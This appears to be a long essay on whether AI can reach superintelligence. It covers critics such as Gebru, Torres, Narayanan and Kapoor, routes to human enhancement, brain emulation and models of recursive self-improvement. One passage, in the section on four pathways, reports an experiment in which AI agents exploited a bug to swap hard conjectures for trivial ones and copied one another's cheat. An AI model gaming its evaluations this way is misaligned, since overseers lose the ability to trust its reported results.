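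Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, study the origins of the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a 2024 paper, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one bundle of related movements and trace to eugenics. The first wave of eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and the second hoped to do it through genetic engineering and individual choice. The link is real in at least one case, because Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and its members use the language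 of "safety" to evade accountability.

As with Stross's remark about Fedorov, knowing where a forecast came from doesn't tell us whether it is true. The bundle also groups people who want opposite things. Torres observes that effective altruists and accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future, but a shared vision matters less if one side wants to forbid what the other is building. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so a promise of "safe AGI" isn't an ordinary engineering promise. Gebru and Torres prefer systems with a definite purpose.

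Fisher and Severini offer the most careful version of the political criticism. They examine how belief in the singularity sustains itself, and say they don't aim to discredit the forecast. Vinge noted in 1993 that superintelligence would be such an advantage that people would race to build it first. Anyone who thinks it is inevitable therefore has a reason to build it, and each new competitor makes it look more inevitable to the rest. Fisher and Severini also show how the belief came to seem scientifically respectable. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts. But only 31% of the people asked replied to the main survey, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who attend conferences about general AI are more likely than most to think it's coming.

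That is a good reason to distrust the survey, but a motive alone is a weaker reason to distrust a claim. Locksmiths gain when people fear burglars, but the danger of burglary is still real. The accusation also takes contradictory forms. Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI, says that executives who warn of catastrophe want regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. O'Sullivan says that they want to avoid regulation. If the same warnings can serve either purpose, they aren't strong evidence of either. Some people also gave something up to warn the public, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023.

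By late 2026 the executives were asking for more regulation than O'Sullivan's account allows for. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei followed his call for a slower pace with a five-part plan for legislation, including outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A company that only wanted to be left alone would hardly propose that, though Andreessen would answer that a rich company can afford tests that a new one can't. Fisher and Severini's account of a self-sustaining race fits events better. Companies that say they would prefer to go slower have mostly kept going, and each can point to the others as the reason.

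### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species and describe it as a tool that people can and should control. They do not think AI is a fraud or that its progress is about to stall. Thorstad questions how fast machine ability can grow, but their argument allows for it to grow quickly. They argue that machine ability affects society through a long chain of causes, most of which are slow.

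The process has four steps. Researchers find methods that give models new abilities, and companies turn the models into products. Early users then learn to work with the products. The last and slowest step is adaptation, when organizations, laws and training change to suit the technology. Narayanan's favourite example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and belts and gears carried its power to every machine. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric generator gained little. The gains took 40 years to arrive, because owners first had to see that electricity could go anywhere, so they could lay out the building around the order of the work.

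*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) sums up part of the argument as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

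The same reasoning applies inside a job. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI speeds up a share p of a job by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

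1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. With p at one third and s at 100, the job goes only 1.49 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would raise that to 1.5, because the rest of the work would still take as long as before.

On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the big economic effects of AI will take decades. They expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI, much as a crane operator controls a machine that does the lifting. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. When forecasters who expect superintelligence soon asked them about 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would look pretty much like 2025.

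They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. In their view, people owe most of their abilities to learning and tools, not to their brains, and AI is one of those tools. They therefore think the fair comparison is between a machine on its own and people who can use that machine. Genewein and colleagues limited their human experts to 2010 technology to avoid that comparison. Both approaches are defensible, but the 2010 limit helps measure how capable the machine is, while letting people use the machine tests whether it still needs them.

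### What 2026 did to the prediction

Some of the year's evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan reports that over about two years of model releases, accuracy on two benchmarks rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% may always succeed at the same seven tasks out of ten, or it may fail at any task three times in ten without warning. A business could use the first agent for those seven tasks but could hardly use the second for anything unsupervised.

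*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do AI research. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, spent less than half of their budget for using AI models, and mostly responded to criticism from their own reviewing software by adding caveats. Kapoor and Narayanan call the findings tentative. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading.

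Other evidence went against them. In the July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great science, when someone connects seemingly unrelated fields. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later. Narayanan can point out that he expected AI to excel wherever a computer can check the answer, and a computer did check this proof. Mowshowitz notes that the checked version originally ran to 17.4 million lines. But a checker only tests whether an argument works, and the creative part was deciding which argument to try.

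The mistake leaves the four-link chain intact, because a proof about prime numbers doesn't change how hospitals are organized. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in 2025 that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they predict slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they have founded a research organization to study the bottlenecks later in the chain. A drawback of this position is that few laboratory results could count against it.

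In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the limits on AI are mostly outside the machine, so a machine that redesigned itself would still run into them. They conceded only in a footnote that recursive self-improvement would make their argument more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 Narayanan was presenting the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one from self-improvement. The blogger Scott Alexander had pressed them on this point.

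A more general reply starts from Amdahl's formula, where the overall gain depends heavily on p, the share of a job that AI can speed up. If AI could do 99% of a job a hundred times faster, the whole job would go about 50 times as fast, and machines might also learn to do the deciding and delivering. Not every user has to reorganize, either. Factory owners were slow partly because they already had factories, while a new firm can build itself around AI from the start. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, adds that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, its own author included. Critics usually accuse believers in the singularity of wishful thinking, but the same charge can be made against the critics.

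Slow adoption gives much less protection against attacks than against disruption. A new drug has to get through trials, regulators and doctors before it helps anyone, but one person is enough to use a new way of breaking encryption. In early December 2026, after what US security agencies described as recent advances in cryptography, the government and eight large technology companies urged everyone to move rapidly to new forms of encryption. In response, Mowshowitz warned that AI will crack things nobody had thought to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they have always argued for resilience, which means making society better at absorbing shocks. But banks and governments replace their software as slowly as other institutions do, and an attacker could exploit that delay.

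## What would have to be built

A superintelligence would have to be built before it could have any effects, which institutions could then delay by adopting AI slowly. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intellect, which were computers, networks, brain–computer interfaces and biology. The last two fit the word "transhuman" because they start from a living person. The computer route does not, and the network route may or may not include people.

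Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building pure AI, because evolution has already given humans the abilities that are hardest to build. Over the past thirty years, however, AI has advanced faster than intelligence amplification. A programmer can change an AI system and test it again the same afternoon, while most experiments on improving a human brain require surgery or a pregnancy.

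### Connecting a person to a computer

A brain implant uses electrodes to pick up electrical pulses from nearby neurons. A program learns which patterns of pulses go with which intended movements or sounds, then moves a cursor or speaks the words. In January 2024 Neuralink implanted 1,024 electrodes in Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed man who now plays computer games by thought. By September 2025 twelve people had Neuralink's implant. At the University of California, Davis, a man who lost his speech to motor neurone disease talks through 256 electrodes at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. The software gets roughly 97% of his words right.

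An implant that made someone superhuman would have to carry far more information. Vinge estimated that a link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, if surgeons could place a vast number of electrodes precisely enough. But the brain might not be able to use that much. In 2025 the neurobiologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated that human behaviour expresses only about ten bits a second, although the senses take in around a billion. A fast typist reaches that rate by typing 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, since English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. If thought is equally slow, a keyboard can already keep up with it.

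An implant might still help by reaching processes that don't show up directly in behaviour, such as forming memories. But its designers would need to know what the brain signals involved mean, and nobody knows this in enough detail. Vinge saw this difficulty and suggested experiments in which an animal embryo's brain would grow around the electrodes and learn to use them.

He also suggested a form of amplification that needs no surgery, letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. For a while these teams played better than computers alone, because the humans could see things the machines missed. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

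### Selecting embryos

The biological route that companies already sell is embryo selection. Couples who use in vitro fertilization often have several embryos to choose from. A company can read each embryo's DNA, add up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants, and rank the embryos by predicted intelligence. The expected gain in IQ over an average embryo of the same couple is roughly

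gain = E(n) × 15 × √(r²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score predicts. The formula halves r² because siblings share about half of the relevant variation. E(n) is how far the best of n embryos tends to lie above the average, and for ten embryos it is 1.54.

The best scores published in 2018 predicted 7–10% of the variation, enough for a gain of about four to five IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that managers at the American company Heliospect claimed a gain of more than six points. A score that predicted 50% would give 11.5 points, the figure Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 for nearly complete knowledge of the genes involved. The real gains may be smaller, because the scores partly reflect differences in wealth and education between families as well as differences in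 genes.

Even 11.5 points would only turn an average child into a bright one, and the child would need twenty years to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom therefore considered speeding this up by making eggs and sperm from the embryos' own stem cells and breeding several generations in the laboratory. They estimated that ten generations might add up to 130 points. Nobody can yet do this with human cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs with DNA from skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Researchers also don't know whether variants that help within the normal range would still add up so far beyond it.

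### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would produce a mind that runs on a computer but has a human past, so it falls between the human and machine routes on Vinge's list, which doesn't include it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from mere simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would reproduce the processes inside the brain, so it would either find the memory or report that it had none.

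The work has three parts. Researchers must scan the brain's wiring, interpret the scan by finding out how each part behaves, and run the resulting model. (*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on LessWrong, calls the interpretation "functionalization".)

To scan a brain, researchers preserve it chemically after death, remove very thin layers and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the pictures, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In September 2026 an international team published the first connectome of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, seven microscopes ran for a year to photograph tissue the size of a poppy seed, which has 124 million connections.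 The table gives UKRI's count of the fly's neurons, and its other figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Tissue mapped | Neurons | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | all |
| Male fruit fly | 166,700, including the nerve cord | all |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of cortex | about 120,000 | 0.2% |
| Human, 1 mm³ of cortex | about 16,000, of which people have fully checked 104 | 0.00007% |

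A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly's nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning it in the same time would take around 100,000 of them. The images would take up at least two zettabytes before compression, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

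Checking the software's work used to be an even bigger obstacle. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. AI has since cut the errors so much that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging. Recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron in total, and at that price a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

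Interpretation may be harder than scanning. After the fly map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answers that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly made little use of what it saw and could play only the one track it had learned. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out how strong they are, how long a signal takes to cross them and how each neuron responds. In 2024 a team led by Philip Shiu gave every neuron in a fly model the same properties, and the model still predicted which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts towards sugar. This works partly because flies' brains are wired very similarly. As Mineault points out, function in the mammalian cortex depends more on learning, so one set of assumed properties is less likely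 to suit every human brain.

Recordings from a living brain could fill in the missing properties, but nobody has yet recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest anyone has come is about 80%, in young zebrafish. Light scatters too much in a mouse's brain for microscopes to image far below the surface, and doctors record from single human neurons only in tiny regions, usually during treatment. For people, then, researchers would have to work out how a living brain behaved by examining its structure after death.

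A map of a brain's wiring is still far from an emulation, as the roundworm shows. Scientists published the wiring of its 300 or so neurons in 1986. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes that a real simulation should react as the worm does when poked or exposed to light, and that its errors shouldn't build up over time. Forty years after the wiring was published, models reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, but none meets every requirement for an emulation.

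Running the model is probably the easiest part. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, a whole human brain would fit in the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 large Nvidia AI chips. The biggest data centres have far more chips than that.

The online overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls it increasingly plausible that researchers will emulate small brains, such as a fly's, within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem, so more money and better AI could shorten that. (Whether the person whose brain it was would survive is a separate question.)

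### Four pathways for AI

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AI at the level of an average person to superintelligence, all of which developers could follow at once. They list seven frictions for the four pathways together, though most affect some pathways more than others.

The easiest pathway to forecast is more of the same, with more chips, larger models and more data. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computing. Multiplied together, these give the yearly growth of effective compute:

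1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to a tenfold increase each year. After ten years at that rate, the world could run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy it can run now. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect costs to fall about fourfold a year, so a job that takes a billion dollars of computing today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

Scaling could run short of money, chips or energy. It could also run short of good text to train on, perhaps this decade, although AI systems can generate some of their own data by practising in simulations. Each increase in computing might also improve ability less than the last.

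The second pathway is a new method, since scaling up today's neural networks may not be enough. They don't keep learning from experience after training, and they have trouble with long plans. Nobody can forecast such a breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that a system trained on human ideas can recombine them but can't form new ones from raw observation. They think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, machines would have to find new concepts by observation and experiment.

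The third possibility is a collective of AI systems, which resembles Vinge's network but doesn't need human users. Millions of human-level systems could divide up a problem as a research institute does, and a machine in charge could communicate with every member directly, without layers of managers. But human organizations gain much of their strength from members who know different things, and a million copies of one model may all overlook the same thing.

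The fourth pathway is recursive improvement. AI systems can write better code for their successors, produce data for them to learn from, or specialize and reinvest the effort this saves. How fast this could happen depends partly on whether research gets harder as scientists use up the easier ideas. It also depends on evaluation, because a system can't reliably improve if nobody can tell whether a new version is better. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove ever harder conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

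The last friction, deliberate slowdown, could affect every pathway. Accidents or public anger might lead governments to cap AI progress, though Genewein and colleagues think competition between countries could override a cap.

### What digital minds can do that people can't

On any of these pathways, AI would have advantages that no implant or gene can give a person. It could read several books in seconds. More computing power would let it think faster or consider more possibilities at once, and it could hold far more in memory. It could outlast its hardware by moving to a better computer. It could also copy itself along with everything it has learned, and identical copies could share what each one learns.

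A human expert takes decades to train and cannot be copied. Once a machine has the same expertise, its owner can start a thousand copies and stop them the same day. Emulated people could have most of these advantages too, which is the best reason to regard emulation as a serious rival to AI.

### How far AI had come by December 2026

AI is the only one of these routes that already outperforms the best humans at some difficult intellectual work. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

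On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, each with a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d they are

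determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms. The minus signs in the determinant make most of this work unnecessary, and a shortcut that students learn computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. No one had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the proofs show that none exists, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

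The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the problem. An operator is a rule that transforms a space, as a rotation does. When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper constructs such an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

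AI does well at large engineering jobs too. Genewein and colleagues give two examples. In one, AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In the other, it found and confirmed nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them.

These results weaken the view that AI can only repeat what people already know. They don't settle the question of the abstraction barrier, because people posed both mathematical problems and invented the terms used to state them. The results also come from fields where a machine can test its own work quickly and easily. A superintelligence in the usual sense would have to do as well in medicine or politics, where tests are slow and people disagree about what counts as success.

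### Limits that no design can avoid

Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Some of the limits are logical; no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. Such limits often matter less than they seem to. No feasible computer can play perfect chess, but programs still beat every human.

Time is a more practical limit. If nobody can simulate a human body accurately enough, a ten-year trial of a drug against ageing takes ten years, however clever its designer. The speed of light also restricts large minds. A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth along the surface. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, that delay would feel like eighteen hours, so a planet-sized superintelligence might work more like a group of minds exchanging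 messages than a single mind.

Landauer's principle sets the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A recent AI chip does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 1,000 watts, or 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would use about 170,000 times the minimum energy.

Bremermann's limit concerns speed. It allows a kilogram of matter to process at most

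c²/h ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second

where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Suppose that the same chip weighs a kilogram and processes a thousand bits per operation, which makes 2 × 10¹⁸ bits a second. Computronium at Bremermann's limit would be about 10³² times as fast. If computing per kilogram grew by 1.5 times a year, as computing per dollar has, engineers would need about 180 years to get there.

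This roughly agrees with Kurzweil's "few centuries", but only if the trend never slows down. Nobody has a design for such a machine. The limit treats all of the kilogram's mass as energy available for computing, which is as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb releases. Superintelligence doesn't need such extreme conditions. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so ordinary matter can support human-level thought at a tiny fraction of these speeds. The limits are therefore a much stronger objection to Kurzweil's sixth epoch than to Good's ultraintelligent machine.

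### If AI gets there first

On present evidence, AI will probably lead to superintelligence well before implants, embryo selection or emulation do. This is consistent with Chalmers's argument, which requires only one method that developers can keep improving, such as machine learning.

Superintelligence arriving before human enhancement is more awkward for Mantatov and Tutubalin, because their "transhuman" stage would begin while nearly everyone still had an ordinary human brain. Enhancement would have to come later, probably with the help of AI, which already traces neurons in brain scans and interprets signals from implants. The stage would then become transhuman only if the alliance they predict succeeded. Kurzweil's merger of people with their technology would also come after machines had overtaken us, unless AI sped up the biology first. Fedorov's demand that people transform themselves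 by their own effort would be the hardest to meet, because there would be so little time.

Whether human enhancement or AI comes first also affects safety. If enhancement came first, people with better minds could help decide whether to build a superintelligence and what goals to give it. Otherwise, people much like those alive today will have to make those decisions.

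## Whether AI progress can feed on itself

If AI reaches human level before anyone has enhanced a human brain, its further progress will depend on AI research, and AI systems already do part of that research. Better systems can do more of it, which should lead to still better systems. Chalmers and Bostrom both built their arguments on this loop, but neither showed that the gains wouldn't shrink with each cycle. Kurzweil's argument also depends on the loop, because each of his S-curves levels off unless a new source of progress takes over.

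### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that growth that took machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that physics permits it isn't enough. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow to produce such a gap, since a quantity that grows 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

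Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, leaving the harder ones. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry's research effort grew enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad expects machines to face the same decline, because the easy discoveries will be gone no matter who does the research.

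One slow step can also hold up everything else, as Amdahl's law implies. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, which take years to build. Physics also limits hardware, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across.

Thorstad's remaining reason is that ability grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chip of 1972 had 3,500 transistors and the best of 2022 had 114 billion, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose at best linearly.

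He also rejects Chalmers's example of Turing. It comes from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains will continue.

### When more researchers make up for harder ideas

Falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion, because research effort can rise at the same time. Economists put both in one equation, which *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies to AI:

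dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy ideas that AI researchers have used up: removing duplicated text from training data and balancing a model's size against the amount of data. λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, the speedup is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work.

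While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software supplies more research effort, so E grows with A. In the simplest case E = A, and then

dA/dt = A^(1 + λ − β)

As in Sandberg's general form, A reaches infinity in finite time if the exponent is above 1, which here means λ > β. The ratio r = λ/β is called the return to research, and its critical value is 1. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves more generally that runaway growth requires improvement to rise more than proportionally with capability.

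Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes six months. Each doubling then takes about 6% less time than the one before if r is 1.1, and about 8% more if r is 0.9. The table gives the years needed to reach each level.

| Software quality, relative to the start | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| about a thousand times | 7.2 | 5 | 3.8 |
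| about a million times | 22.9 | 10 | 5.9 |
| about a trillion times | 130 | 20 | 7.5 |
| infinite | never | never | 8.2 |

After one year, quality has roughly quadrupled in all three cases, so an observer would have trouble telling them apart. Even in the case that fizzles out, quality improves a thousandfold in about seven years.

It therefore matters which hypothesis Thorstad has refuted. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer him by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments behind it and is less exposed to the objections. A burst of progress that took AI well past its overseers and then stopped could leave them as little time to react as a mathematical singularity would. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract,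 similarly considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a rapid, dangerous change in capabilities credible.

Thorstad sees a pattern in such replies. The description of his interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, says that people keep "backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". Falling back on a weaker claim is legitimate if it still supports the conclusion that matters. It may well support conclusions about safety, but it does not support Kurzweil's sixth epoch or Chalmers's AI++, which need growth to continue for much longer.

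Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using a growth model and evidence from machine learning. Thorstad's own figures for chips support their case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a technology grows steadily, the return to research is the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Doubling every two years is a continuous rate of about 35% a year, and an eighteen-fold rise in effort over 43 years is about 7% a year, so the return is about 5, far above the critical value. Growth in chips didn't become explosive, because chips weren't doing the research and the industry had to hire people to do it.

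So the eighteen-fold fall is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Thorstad's point about ability is stronger, because the return of 5 is measured in transistors. If doubling the transistors on a chip makes the researcher it supports only slightly better, the return in research ability is much lower.

Estimates for software are too imprecise to settle whether AI progress can feed on itself. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson drew on a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues of how research effort turns into better algorithms. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed a misplaced decimal point, and the corrected 90% interval for one of the estimates of r runs from 0.82 to 2.42. That range includes both values at which software progress would fizzle out and values at which it would explode.

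### Do copies of one researcher add up?

Setting E equal to A assumes that software twice as good provides twice as much research effort. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson make a similar assumption by default, that research effort rises in proportion to effective compute. The same reader objected that people bring different ideas, training and backgrounds to a laboratory, whereas copies of an AI are identical.

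The reply was a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher whom a company can duplicate. A company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava is as good as the first. The copies start with the same ideas, but they can retrain and develop new ones, as engineers do. The reader accepted that the contributions of a few Avas would add up. But a large company staffed entirely by them would have all her blind spots, and science has often advanced through fierce disagreement between people who think differently.

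A small change in this assumption can reverse the outcome. If research effort grew only as A^0.8, an explosion would require 0.8λ > β, or r > 1.25, so the case with r = 1.1 in the table would fizzle out.

Many copies of Ava would probably help a lot when the work consists of a thousand separate experiments, but little when progress depends on one idea that Ava is unlikely to have. Companies could make the copies more varied by training them differently, although nobody knows how much that would help.

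The copies would also need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, the simulation begins when 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher. That is 900 times as much thinking, but the company would not have 900 times as many chips to test the results on. Two economists tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but their findings were inconclusive. Forethought concedes that its own results depend significantly on guesswork.

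### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of people and chips stays the same. In their model, this happens if

return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while staff and chips also grew roughly threefold. The last term is about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

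Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI multiplied their output by four, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have multiplied their output by more than nine. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is too high.

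They call this a rough calculation, and changing one of its inputs could reverse the result. They also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the same 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

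The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. It could cross the threshold for a while and then weaken. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that a model depends on, the others eventually hold the model back, and a routine that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Sales add a separate, slower loop, because a company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips.

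Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

R = (share of the gain that reaches the next system × gain in research productivity) / increase in difficulty

Suppose a small improvement in a company's AI could make research 30% more productive, but only two-thirds of that gain survives testing, review and training, and the remaining problems are 25% harder. The ratio of the surviving gain to the added difficulty is then R = 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, and the effect dies away over successive generations. If the company reviews work more efficiently, so that 90% of the gain survives, R rises to 0.27/0.25 = 1.08 and the effect grows, even though the AI is no more intelligent. On this account, no particular level of intelligence sets off the explosion.

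Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none could alone. For example, if each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and adds another 0.4 through what the other learns from it, the combined number is 1.1.

Adding researchers can't speed up the process indefinitely. Burtsev mentions limits on how much work can be done in parallel and how well researchers can coordinate. Even without those limits, each improvement has to go through a development cycle before it can help produce the next. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain can't double faster than every six months, however much research effort goes in. Forethought expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten this cycle.

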